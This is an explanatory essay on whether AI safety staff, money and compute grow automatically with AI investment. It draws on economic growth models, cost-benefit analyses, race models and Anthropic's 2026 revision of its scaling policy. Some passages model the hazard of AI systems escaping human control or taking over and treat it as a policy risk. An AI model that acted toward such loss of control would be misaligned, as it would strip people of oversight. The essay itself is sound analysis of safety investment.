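# Do AI safety resources grow automatically with AI capability and investment?

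## What it means for safety resources to keep pace

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Part of it is research into how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, how to see what goes on inside it, and how to test it for dangerous abilities. The rest is guarding models already in use. All of this takes people, money and computing power (usually shortened to "compute", meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them). Safety competes for these resources with the business of building and selling more capable models, which has grown very fast. Safety resources might grow along with that business, as a firm's legal department grows with the firm, or they might grow only when people push for them.

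Whether safety resources grow automatically affects how much difference a donor's money or a researcher's career makes. Suppose a foundation pays for ten safety researchers this year. If the industry would have hired ten people for the same work two years later anyway, the foundation has made that work happen two years earlier. If nobody would ever have hired them, all of their research is due to the foundation. Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, on when to work on reducing existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers), lists this among the ways early effort can be wasted. Its example is someone who spends a decade making AI safer when mainstream AI research would have done the job anyway. For this and other reasons, such as the chance of picking the wrong problem, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific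 research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

Safety resources can grow and still fall behind, because more capable systems may need more safety work. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds that they now do. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company has always put a substantial fraction of its efforts into the risks of AI, but that he has become convinced developers must slow the advance of capability so that prevention has time to keep up.

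### The terms

Safety resources are the staff, money and compute devoted to preventing harm from AI systems. They include, for example, an engineer who tests whether a model will help a user make a pathogen, her salary, and the chips she runs the tests on. The safety share is the fraction of total staff, money or compute devoted to safety. If 100 of a company's 2,000 employees work on safety, its safety share of staff is 5 per cent, but its safety share of compute may be quite different.

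Safety resources grow automatically when the industry's expansion leads to that growth without a deliberate campaign for it. Economists call such growth endogenous. For example, a company might double its sales, receive twice as many complaints about misuse, and hire twice as many people to deal with them. A foundation that pays to retrain physicists as safety researchers is instead engaged in field-building, which is deliberate work to enlarge the field.

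An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one per cent. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, puts the elasticity of the pace of AI research with respect to compute at one half. At that elasticity, a company that halves its research compute slows its research to about 71 per cent of its former pace.

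Required effort is the amount of safety work needed to keep the risk from AI at a given level. A few testers may be enough for a company whose model only writes text. If the company then lets the model run programs on a customer's network, it will probably need more testers to keep the chance of a serious accident from rising.

### Two exponents

Call investment in AI $I$. Let safety resources $S$ grow as $I$ to the power $a$, and let required effort $R$ grow as $I$ to the power $b$. Then $a$ is the elasticity of safety resources under automatic growth, $b$ is the elasticity of required effort, and the adequacy ratio, effort supplied over effort required, follows by division:

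$$S \propto I^{a}, \qquad R \propto I^{b}, \qquad \frac{S}{R} \propto I^{\,a-b}$$

The risk falls when this ratio rises. If investment rises tenfold and $b = 1$, required effort also rises tenfold. With $a = 0.7$, safety resources grow by a factor of $10^{0.7}$, or about 5, so the adequacy ratio halves. Someone who looked only at the field's fivefold growth might well conclude that things were improving. With $a = 1.2$, safety resources grow nearly sixteenfold and the ratio rises by a factor of about 1.6.

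A constant safety share is the case $a = 1$, since the share itself grows as $I^{a-1}$. It is easy to mistake for standing still. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a company that keeps 5 per cent of it on safety has twice as much safety compute after half a year and four times as much after a year. Even so, a constant share is enough only if $b$ is at most 1. The factor by which the adequacy ratio changes, after investment has grown tenfold, depends on both exponents:

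| | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.7$ | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| $a = 1$ (constant share) | 3.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| $a = 1.2$ | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Promises about safety spending are usually percentages, and their wording determines which row they belong in. Gan mentions two examples. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, an amount that would grow as those budgets grow. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, on aligning systems far more intelligent than people. This is a fixed amount that doesn't increase with the company's compute, so its $a$ is zero.

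The adequacy ratio changes faster when investment grows faster. With $a - b$ at −0.3, the ratio falls by about 19 per cent a year if investment doubles every year, and by about 10 per cent a year if investment takes two years to double. Slower growth of the kind Amodei wants therefore delays the shortfall, but in this model it cannot make the ratio rise. That would require changing $a$ or $b$, or adding effort from outside.

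### Why required effort might rise

In a moving-target model, the required effort rises as AI systems become more capable. Whether AI safety fits this model depends on the kind of problem it is. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from ongoing ones. Fire safety can be once-and-done, since builders can use fire-resistant materials in buildings much larger than anyone first had in mind. Computer security is ongoing because each advance in the underlying infrastructure opens new routes of attack. Most real problems have something of both, and Cotton-Barratt concedes this about his own examples, noting that particular security holes often have clean fixes.

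He plots the safety investment needed to avert the risk against investment in capability. If both axes are logarithmic, the slope of the curve is $b$. A problem that only has to be solved once gives a flat line, $b = 0$. A constant "safety tax", say ten dollars on safety for every hundred on capability, gives a line at 45 degrees, $b = 1$. Where the curve is steeper than that, safety needs a larger share of investment as capability investment grows.

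The slope can change as a technology develops. A powerless technology needs almost no safety work, and a fully mature one needs a steady amount, because nothing general remains to be discovered about making it stronger or safer. Cotton-Barratt expects a peak in between, when people must work out how to make the technology safe as well as keep it safe. The exponent $b$ would then be above 1 before the peak, below 1 after it, and 1 once the technology is mature. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability. If he is right, an estimate of $b$ from the years of ordinary chatbots would be a poor guide to the years that follow.

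Each level of risk that people might tolerate also has its own curve, and the curves lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives a version of this model that needs no units. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. Whatever the standard of safety, the task is to keep the frontier inside the range. The adequacy ratio falls below 1 where the frontier leaves the range. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), restating Carlsmith's model, explains that the only way left to avoid unsafe development is then to hold capability back.

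Nobody has measured $b$. The worked example sets it to 1 for convenience, but a recent model in which the danger grows with capability shows how much the choice matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the danger of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard, which is the chance per month that this happens if it has not happened yet, rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge grows. Gan takes the inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer the results as estimates. On those inputs, the hazard from the last and most capable model, without protection, would be about 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With every chip working on safety, one halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months.

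In these equations, halving the hazard takes the same amount of knowledge however high the hazard was beforehand. Suppose the hazard grows in proportion to investment, and investment grows at a steady rate. The developer then needs the same number of extra halvings every year. If each halving took a fixed amount of compute, the effort required per year would stay flat as investment grew, and $b$ would be about zero. But Gan assumes that learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount, so each halving takes more chips as total compute grows, and $b$ is 1. No experiment decides between the two assumptions, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

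### Yearly effort and accumulated effort

Safety research accumulates, since a technique for seeing inside models stays known after its funding ends. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) therefore models a philanthropist whose spending builds up a stock of research. The adequacy ratio should arguably compare stocks too, but most available figures are for yearly flows. Under steady exponential growth, stocks and flows grow at the same rate. If effort per year is $e^{gt}$, and has been growing that way for a long time, the total to date is $e^{gt}/g$, which is the yearly figure times a constant. For example, effort of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units in successive years gives running totals of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, so after the first few years the total also roughly doubles each year. The exponents $a$ and $b$ therefore apply to totals as well as to yearly flows.

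The equivalence fails when growth speeds up or slows down, because the total lags behind. It also ignores the fact that some research cannot be done in a single year, whereas in the series just given, more than half of all the work ever done dates from the latest year. Ord compares research to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be finished before the next is started, though this was the consideration in his essay he was least sure of. His case for leaving specific research until later also rested on surveys that put roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050, which in 2014 was 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, drew the opposite lesson from uncertainty about the date, arguing that people may be investing too little in the scenarios where AI comes soon, even if these are unlikely, because in those scenarios nobody will have time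 to act later. Even if automatic growth supplied ample effort by 2040, that effort would come too late to deal with a dangerous system in 2030.

### From resources to relevant effort

The simple model counts all safety researchers equally, whatever they work on and however much they get done. But reducing a particular risk depends on relevant effort, which is safety resources multiplied by the fraction devoted to that risk and by their productivity. Suppose investment rises tenfold and a field grows from 100 people to 500, while the fraction working on loss of control falls from 40 per cent to 16. The number of people on that problem only doubles, from 40 to 80. If better tools let each of them do 50 per cent more, relevant effort triples. The exponent is 0.7 for headcount alone, but about 0.5 for relevant effort. The simple model can therefore use total resources only if the other two factors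 stay constant.

Safety resources are unlikely to keep pace automatically with AI capability and investment. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability, warns that some safety problems go away as models improve, while others get worse or appear for the first time. For example, better general ability can make a model more truthful but also more useful to someone building a weapon. A team that keeps working on a problem that is going away still counts as safety staff, but it no longer contributes to work on the problems that remain.

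Each unit of safety resources can become less productive as the total grows. In Gan's risk-ceiling scenario, a company that goes from spending 5 per cent of its compute on safety to spending all of it multiplies its safety compute by 20 but its speed of learning by only 2.7. This result depends on two illustrative settings: half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns. AI systems that do safety research themselves might raise productivity.

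### What observed growth can show about automatic growth

Of the two exponents, $a$ looks easier to estimate because researchers and budgets can be counted, but the counts mix automatic growth with field-building. Suppose investment and the number of safety researchers both rise tenfold over some period. If all the growth in researchers was automatic, $a$ is 1 and the field keeps pace unaided. But if half of the researchers at the end owe their positions to grants and training programmes, and hardly any did at the start, the automatic growth is fivefold and $a$ is about 0.7. Without its donors, that field would have ended the period half as adequate as it began. The total counts are the same in both cases.

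Estimating $a$ from the total number of researchers can also understate it. Suppose donors pay for 90 of the first 100 researchers and still pay for 90 when the field reaches 500. The total has grown fivefold, but the number hired without donor money has grown 41-fold, from 10 to 410. Using the total would give an exponent of 0.7, while the exponent for the industry's own hiring is 1.6.

Sorting researchers by who pays them is also an unreliable way to estimate $a$. A person on a grant might have found a job at an AI company without it, so counting her as field-building understates $a$. Other cases could lead to an overstatement. Ord pointed out that early research can earn a subject enough academic credibility to draw in mainstream researchers, and that an hour of movement building might yield a hundred hours of later work. A company that hires an interpretability researcher today for ordinary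 commercial reasons may therefore be hiring from a discipline that donors paid to create. Some gifts are hard to classify at all. When an employee grows rich on an AI company's shares and spends the money on safety research, the funds come from the industry, but she chose to spend them on safety. Better evidence on $a$ would come from places where investment rose and nobody was building a field, such as developers whom the donors never reached, or older hazardous industries that grew without such donors.

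## The case that safety effort rises with the industry

Some economists think that growth leads to enough spending on safety, because it gives people both the means and the desire to invest in it. On this view, the exponent $a$ rises as far as the danger requires without anyone campaigning for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who began modelling the question at Columbia University, wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety" (quoted in the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*). He later rewrote his model with Philip Trammell, then an economist at Oxford. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude that even people who care only about humanity's survival "should often cheer technological advances despite their short-term hazards". *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses their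 model to present faster AI progress as the solution to AI risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that growth makes the world safer in their model largely because society becomes richer and so adopts severe regulation sooner. Their paper therefore doesn't support leaving AI unregulated.

### Customers, accidents and tools

Customers are the most direct source of pressure for safety. A shop that uses an AI system to handle refunds loses money whenever the system pays the wrong person, so the shop will pay more for a system that does what it is told. Customers have more to lose as they give AI systems more consequential tasks. A bank that lets a model move money could lose that money, which is worse than the embarrassment it risks by letting a model draft letters.

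A small calculation shows how far this pressure might go. Let the value of the work that customers hand over grow in proportion to investment $I$, and let failures destroy a fraction $p$ of it. Suppose that doubling safety effort $S$ halves $p$, while harder tasks push $p$ up, so that $p \propto I^{b}/S$. A developer who bears the customers' losses, through refunds or lower prices, will choose the $S$ that makes losses and safety costs together as small as possible. Leaving out constants, the total cost and the best choice are

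$$\frac{I^{1+b}}{S} + S, \qquad S = I^{(1+b)/2}$$

The exponent $a$ is then halfway between 1 and $b$. If $b = 1.5$, commercial pressure alone gives $a = 1.25$, so the safety share rises, but failures still become somewhat more common. If $b = 0.5$, $a$ is 0.75 and failures become rarer.

This only works for failures that customers experience. A buyer has no commercial reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Buyers also want speed and low cost, which can work against safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect firms to hand more and more decisions to AI for these reasons, and competition to force reluctant firms to follow. This would remove the people who might have caught a mistake.

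Harm to strangers can still bring in money once people see it. An accident makes a danger concrete to managers, voters and officials who had ignored it, and they release money to hire staff. Covid-19 shows how quickly a danger can become concrete. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that Americans cut back their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, giving up nearly 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Over a longer period, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Three hundred years earlier it apparently spent nothing, because hardly anyone thought humanity could destroy itself. They think the estimate is probably much too low for their purposes, since it leaves out regulation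 and measures aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

Covid, however, killed some people before it reached the rest, so the rest had warning. Jones's model of AI includes no such warning, because the risk arrives once, at the end of a period, and either kills everyone or passes. Visible danger should therefore bring in resources for hazards that cause small accidents before large ones. People disagree about whether loss of control over AI is a hazard of this kind.

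Growth also produces tools that improve safety, as when general scientific progress led to vaccines that protected people from plagues. In AI, a larger industry gives safety researchers better models to study and use, and it makes some people rich enough to fund the research. The latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper (2025) separates this effect from the effect of wealth on people's willingness to pay for safety. It finds that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

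### Why richer people buy more safety

The effect of wealth is the part of the case that economists have worked out in detail. Jones and Robert Hall showed in 2007 that as people grow richer, extra life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption, and Jones showed in 2016 that this can lead a society to put safety ahead of growth. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built on their work to model risks that threaten everyone at once, in a draft that became a working paper of the same title in 2020. The economy in this model makes consumption goods $C$ and safety goods $H$, which include anything from non-proliferation treaties to laboratory containment. People work in one sector or the other, and in each sector some of them produce goods while others invent better ways to produce them. The hazard rate $\delta$, here the chance per year of an existential catastrophe,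 is

$$\delta = \bar\delta\, C^{\varepsilon} H^{-\beta}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of the hazard with respect to consumption, and $\beta$ measures how strongly safety goods reduce it. Aschenbrenner illustrates the model with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.3$. At those values, doubling consumption alone raises the hazard by 32 per cent, doubling safety alone cuts it by 19 per cent, and doubling both raises it by 7 per cent. A society that kept a fixed share of its people on safety would therefore face a hazard that grew for ever.

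What saves it is that people get less out of each extra dollar as they grow richer. The satisfaction a person gets from consuming $c$ a year is

$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar u$ sets the value of being alive at all and $\gamma$ measures how fast the worth of an extra dollar (its "marginal utility") falls. With $\gamma = 1.5$, a person whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar at only 35 per cent of what it was worth to her before. An extra year of life becomes worth more to her, since she has more to enjoy in it. Aschenbrenner starts from someone who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. By his formula, doubling her consumption raises the value of a year of life to about $260,000. Safety measures that were too dear for her at first have become a bargain.

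A planner acting for a representative person decides how many people work in each sector. The number working on safety depends on the hazard rate multiplied by the value of life. When both are low, nearly everyone makes consumption goods and the hazard climbs. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, about 95 per cent of workers still make consumption goods at the point representing the present day, when the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year. As the hazard and the value of life rise, the planner moves workers, and later scientists, into safety. The hazard keeps rising for a while because $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\beta$, and it falls only once safety output is far enough ahead of consumption. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, and had already found one for pollution.

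The planner doesn't need any special concern for future generations, because the long-run pattern is the same at any positive discount rate (the rate at which people mark down later benefits). But the safety share has to keep rising, and in the very long run almost everybody works on safety. A company that kept its safety share constant would be following the fixed rule that fails in this model.

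### When safety never catches up

The condition for failure can be written in terms of $a$ and $b$ if consumption replaces investment as the measure of scale. Holding $\delta$ constant requires $H$ to grow as $C^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, so $b = \varepsilon/\beta$, or about 1.33 with Aschenbrenner's illustrative values. A fixed safety share means $a = 1$.

The exponent $a$ also has a ceiling. Let $k$ be the percentage by which output per person rises in the long run when the population, and with it the number of researchers, grows by 1 per cent. (In Aschenbrenner's notation $k$ is $\alpha\lambda/(1-\varphi)$, where $\alpha$ measures how much new ideas add to output, and $\lambda$ and $\varphi$ how quickly the returns to research diminish.) Suppose the planner puts as many people as possible on safety and lets consumption per person stand still. For every 1 per cent of population growth, total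 consumption then grows by 1 per cent and safety output by $1 + k$ per cent. So $a$ cannot exceed $1 + k$ for long unless people become steadily poorer, and safety never catches up if

$$b = \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta} > 1 + k$$

Stopping population growth would not help. Without more researchers safety technology would stop improving as well, and the hazard would stay at a high level until the catastrophe came. The long-run hazard in each case is as follows, leaving out the borderline values:

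| | Fixed safety share | Planner, $\gamma$ at most 1 | Planner, $\gamma$ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b < 1$ | falls to zero | falls to zero | falls to zero |
| $1 < b < 1 + k$ | grows without limit | settles above zero | falls to zero |
| $b > 1 + k$ | grows without limit | grows without limit | grows without limit |

If the hazard settles above zero, a catastrophe is still certain eventually. The hopeful result therefore needs $\gamma$ above 1, and Aschenbrenner thinks most of the evidence, from asset prices and from how much people choose to work, suggests that it is. He takes a range for $k$ of 0.5 to 2 from earlier work on growth, which puts the dividing line between $b = 1.5$ and $b = 3$. Recent evidence of sharply diminishing returns to research favours the lower end. He thinks $b$ is above 1 because the danger seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output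 spent on safety probably rose. He admits he has no good data on that spending and calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

Even in the favourable case, the hazard falls slowly. With his illustrative values, $k = 1$ and a population growing by 1 per cent a year, his formulas give the planner a long-run $a$ of about 1.64, above the required 1.33. The hazard then falls by about 0.11 per cent a year and takes more than 600 years to halve. That is too slow to be very reassuring about an industry whose computing power may double every six months, as in Gan's scenario.

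### What the later version adds

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version is simpler. A civilisation with technology $A$ could consume an amount $A$, but chooses to consume $Ax$ and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous uses of technology. The hazard is

$$\delta = \bar\delta\, A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

with a new meaning for $\alpha$, which is now the elasticity of the hazard with respect to technology. One can measure restraint by $1/x$. Keeping the hazard steady requires restraint to grow as $A^{\alpha/\beta}$, and when $\gamma$ is above 1 the planner's restraint grows, in the long run, as

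$$\frac{1}{x} \propto A^{(\alpha+\gamma-1)/(\beta+\gamma-1)}$$

In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, so the required exponent is 0.5 and the chosen one is 0.6. Chosen restraint grows faster than required restraint whenever $\gamma$ is above 1 and $\beta$ is above $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$, society can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero, which they also count as the destruction of civilisation.

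The simulated civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from the present day onward. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of exposure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose parameter values that put the peak hazard about 25 years from now to make the illustration clear, not to forecast the date.

Hurrying through the stage at which a civilisation cannot yet protect itself makes sense if the danger comes from a technology's mere existence, but it may do nothing for safety, or make things worse, if the danger comes from developing the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of danger from development. They still find that a richer planner spends more on safety in that case,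 at least if technology grows at a steady rate and protection is effective enough. The argument that safety effort grows with wealth is therefore more robust than the argument for haste.

### A planner who counts everyone's risk

The planner weighs everyone's lost consumption against everyone's risk of death, and no real institution is in that position. An AI company pays for its own safety work but would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe.

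Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a good answer to one common version of this worry, that only those who care about the distant future will spend money to prevent extinction. In their model, a planner with any discount rate eventually spends heavily on prevention, because the people now alive have so much to lose. But a company differs from the planner in whose losses it counts. Even a perfectly patient company won't count every living person's death, as the planner does, if it considers only its shareholders' losses.

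They concede more about policy, which they assume is optimal. If it is not, they say, the benefit of growth may shrink or even reverse. They argue that as long as policy will eventually weigh consumption against safety properly, growth brings that day closer, and slowing technology helps only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh this benefit of growth.

They also show how such a failure could happen. Suppose the hazard is $\delta = Ax$, where $A$ is the level of technology and policy sets $x = (1+t)^{-2}$ regardless of how technology changes. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the hazard falls as $(1+t)^{-1.5}$, which is fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever. If technology instead grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the hazard falls only as $(1+t)^{-0.5}$, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Safety policy tightens every year in both cases, but it fails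 in the second because it does not tighten automatically as technology speeds up.

Rivalry can also make the argument fail. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early draft, one participant objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. People in the model value life more as they grow richer, but they face no enemy who might kill them.

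### Does optimal spending predict actual spending?

Jones asks how much people ought to spend to reduce the risks of advanced AI, assuming that someone will build it anyway. United States agencies value an average American life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His baseline case assumes a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Giving no weight to future generations, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. Across ten million runs with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1 per cent, although it is zero in a third of the runs.

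These shares look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending a full year's consumption, about $56,000 per person, would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. His formula appears to include the cost of one year's spending but the benefit of ten. If the cost of all ten years is included, the baseline case justifies no spending, and 15.8 per cent is the right share for a 10 per cent risk rather than a 1 per cent one. Heavy spending may well still be justified, but only if the risk is about as large as the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording.

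The corrected model also gives some idea of how far actual spending could fall short. At the 10 per cent risk, a decision-maker who bears the whole cost of safety spends 15.8 per cent if she counts all the lives at stake and 8.3 per cent if she counts half. If she counts only a fifth, she spends nothing, because even the first dollar buys safety worth less than a dollar to her. A company that counted only the harm to its own staff and shareholders would be far below a fifth. Jones describes the outcome without intervention as almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

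Growiec and Prettner reach a similar verdict from a different model, in which AI able to do all economically valuable work may take control from people. Their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and would often rather not build such AI if that chance cannot be brought to zero. This changes only if life could get better without limit, so that the benefit can outweigh the risk. They note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the probability of human extinction at roughly 10 to 25 per cent and have kept building, and they call present investment in safety vastly insufficient. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have governments spend much more on preventing catastrophes, again without appeal to future generations. All of these economists and philosophers are describing what people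 should spend, and most of them think actual spending falls short.

However, low spending today does not refute the view that spending will rise, because effort can start from almost nothing and still have a high $a$. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers economic models in which societies increasingly prioritize safety over growth as they get richer, and describes them as apparently consistent with the data. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner gives up no consumption for safety until the hazard reaches its peak. They call this a potentially unappealing feature and show that a small change to the hazard function would make the planner start earlier. This delay also makes the simple version of the theory hard to test in time, because until the peak, a society on the best possible path spends the same amount on safety as one that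 will never act.

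## The case that safety effort falls behind unless someone pushes it

People who doubt that AI growth will bring enough safety work make two claims. Some say safety work doesn't grow automatically at all. They argue that a developer left to itself has little reason to guard against a catastrophe, and that most researchers who work on catastrophic risk have jobs because someone campaigned for the work. Others accept that a bigger industry hires more safety staff, but think it hires too few or hires them too late. In terms of the exponents, the first group thinks $a$ would be near zero, or even negative, without the campaigners. The second group thinks $a$ is positive but lower than $b$, or that safety work comes after the dangerous system.

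### Who pays and who is harmed

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. An AI developer pays the whole cost of its safety team, but if its model helps somebody start a pandemic, nearly all the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. However many people die, the company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth.

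A variant of the earlier calculation for customers' losses gives some idea of the shortfall. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $D$ and the developer $V$. As before, doubling safety effort $S$ halves the chance of the catastrophe, and greater capability raises it in proportion to $I^b$. Leaving out constants, the developer and a planner who counts everybody's losses would choose

$$S_{\text{developer}} = \sqrt{V I^{b}}, \qquad S_{\text{planner}} = \sqrt{D I^{b}}$$

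A developer that bears 1 per cent of the harm spends a tenth of what the planner would, and one that bears a ten-thousandth spends a hundredth. But if $V$ and $D$ grow at the same rate, the developer's spending grows as fast as the planner's. The externality then makes safety effort too small but no less automatic. The gap widens only if the possible harm grows faster than the company. For example, if $b = 1$, $V$ grows as $I$ and $D$ grows as $I^2$, the developer's $a$ is 1 and the planner's is 1.5.

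Rivalry makes this worse because it can stop a developer from being deterred even by losses it would bear itself. Suppose a company expects that if it holds back, a rival will launch an equally risky system. The chance of catastrophe is $q$, the prize for launching first is $W$, and the company's own loss in a catastrophe is $L$. Launching is worth $(1-q)W - qL$ and holding back is worth $-qL$. The difference is $(1-q)W$, which doesn't depend on $L$. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Contrary to common intuition, it concludes that even a very large disaster need not deter the racers.

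The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to launch. If $q$ is 10 per cent and holding back makes the rival even 10 per cent less likely to launch, the company does better to hold back whenever $L$ is more than 90 times $W$. That could easily be true for a person who values her own life, but hardly for a company whose losses stop at bankruptcy. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing does make rivals more likely to race, and therefore isn't in a racer's own interest.

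### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety remains when $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

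Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\epsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than a rival's win. In exchange it accepts an extra disaster risk of $\epsilon$, but only in the cases where it wins, so the expected cost is $\epsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost are equal:

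$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, $s$ is 1 and nobody takes any risk. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. A team in a crowded race rarely wins, so it rarely faces the danger of its own shortcuts, but a shortcut still improves its chances by just as much. A booming industry attracts new teams, and in this model that kind of growth lowers safety.

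If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest cut the most. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. It lowers $s$ until the runner-up would have to be too reckless to overtake it, which happens at $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the lead. The formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derive give the following chances of disaster at $e = 1$:

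| What teams know | 2 teams, $\mu = 1$ | 5 teams, $\mu = 1$ | 2 teams, $\mu = 2$ | 5 teams, $\mu = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the top row, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers publish benchmark scores with their models, so the bottom row probably fits better now. The risk falls as $\mu$ rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. It also falls as enmity, $e$, falls. With two teams and $\mu = 1$, halving $e$ cuts the bottom-row risk from 67 to 42 per cent and the top-row risk from 50 per cent to zero. Adding teams makes the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability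 and $\mu$ is high, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

Teams in the model choose their safety effort only once, so it cannot show that effort rising or falling over time. The model also leaves out customers. A reader in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. This is a fair point about ordinary faults, but it applies less to dangers that don't show up in use. The assumption about who suffers matters too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in this model hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model in which safe developers pay more and move more slowly, puts the risk on the unsafe developer alone. That might suit a leak of customer data, but losing control of a powerful AI would also harm people outside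 the company that built it.

### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an attempt to tie safety to capability by rule. If a model became capable of certain dangerous things, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready or else pause training or delay release. A company that followed this rule could not let its models' capabilities get ahead of its safeguards, even if it had commercial reasons to.

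Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It lists the protections that Anthropic plans to provide whatever others do, and a more demanding set that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead, or when its competitors have all made a strong case that their models are safe and it hasn't yet matched them.

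Anthropic's main reason resembles the argument of the race model. If one developer paused while others went on, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

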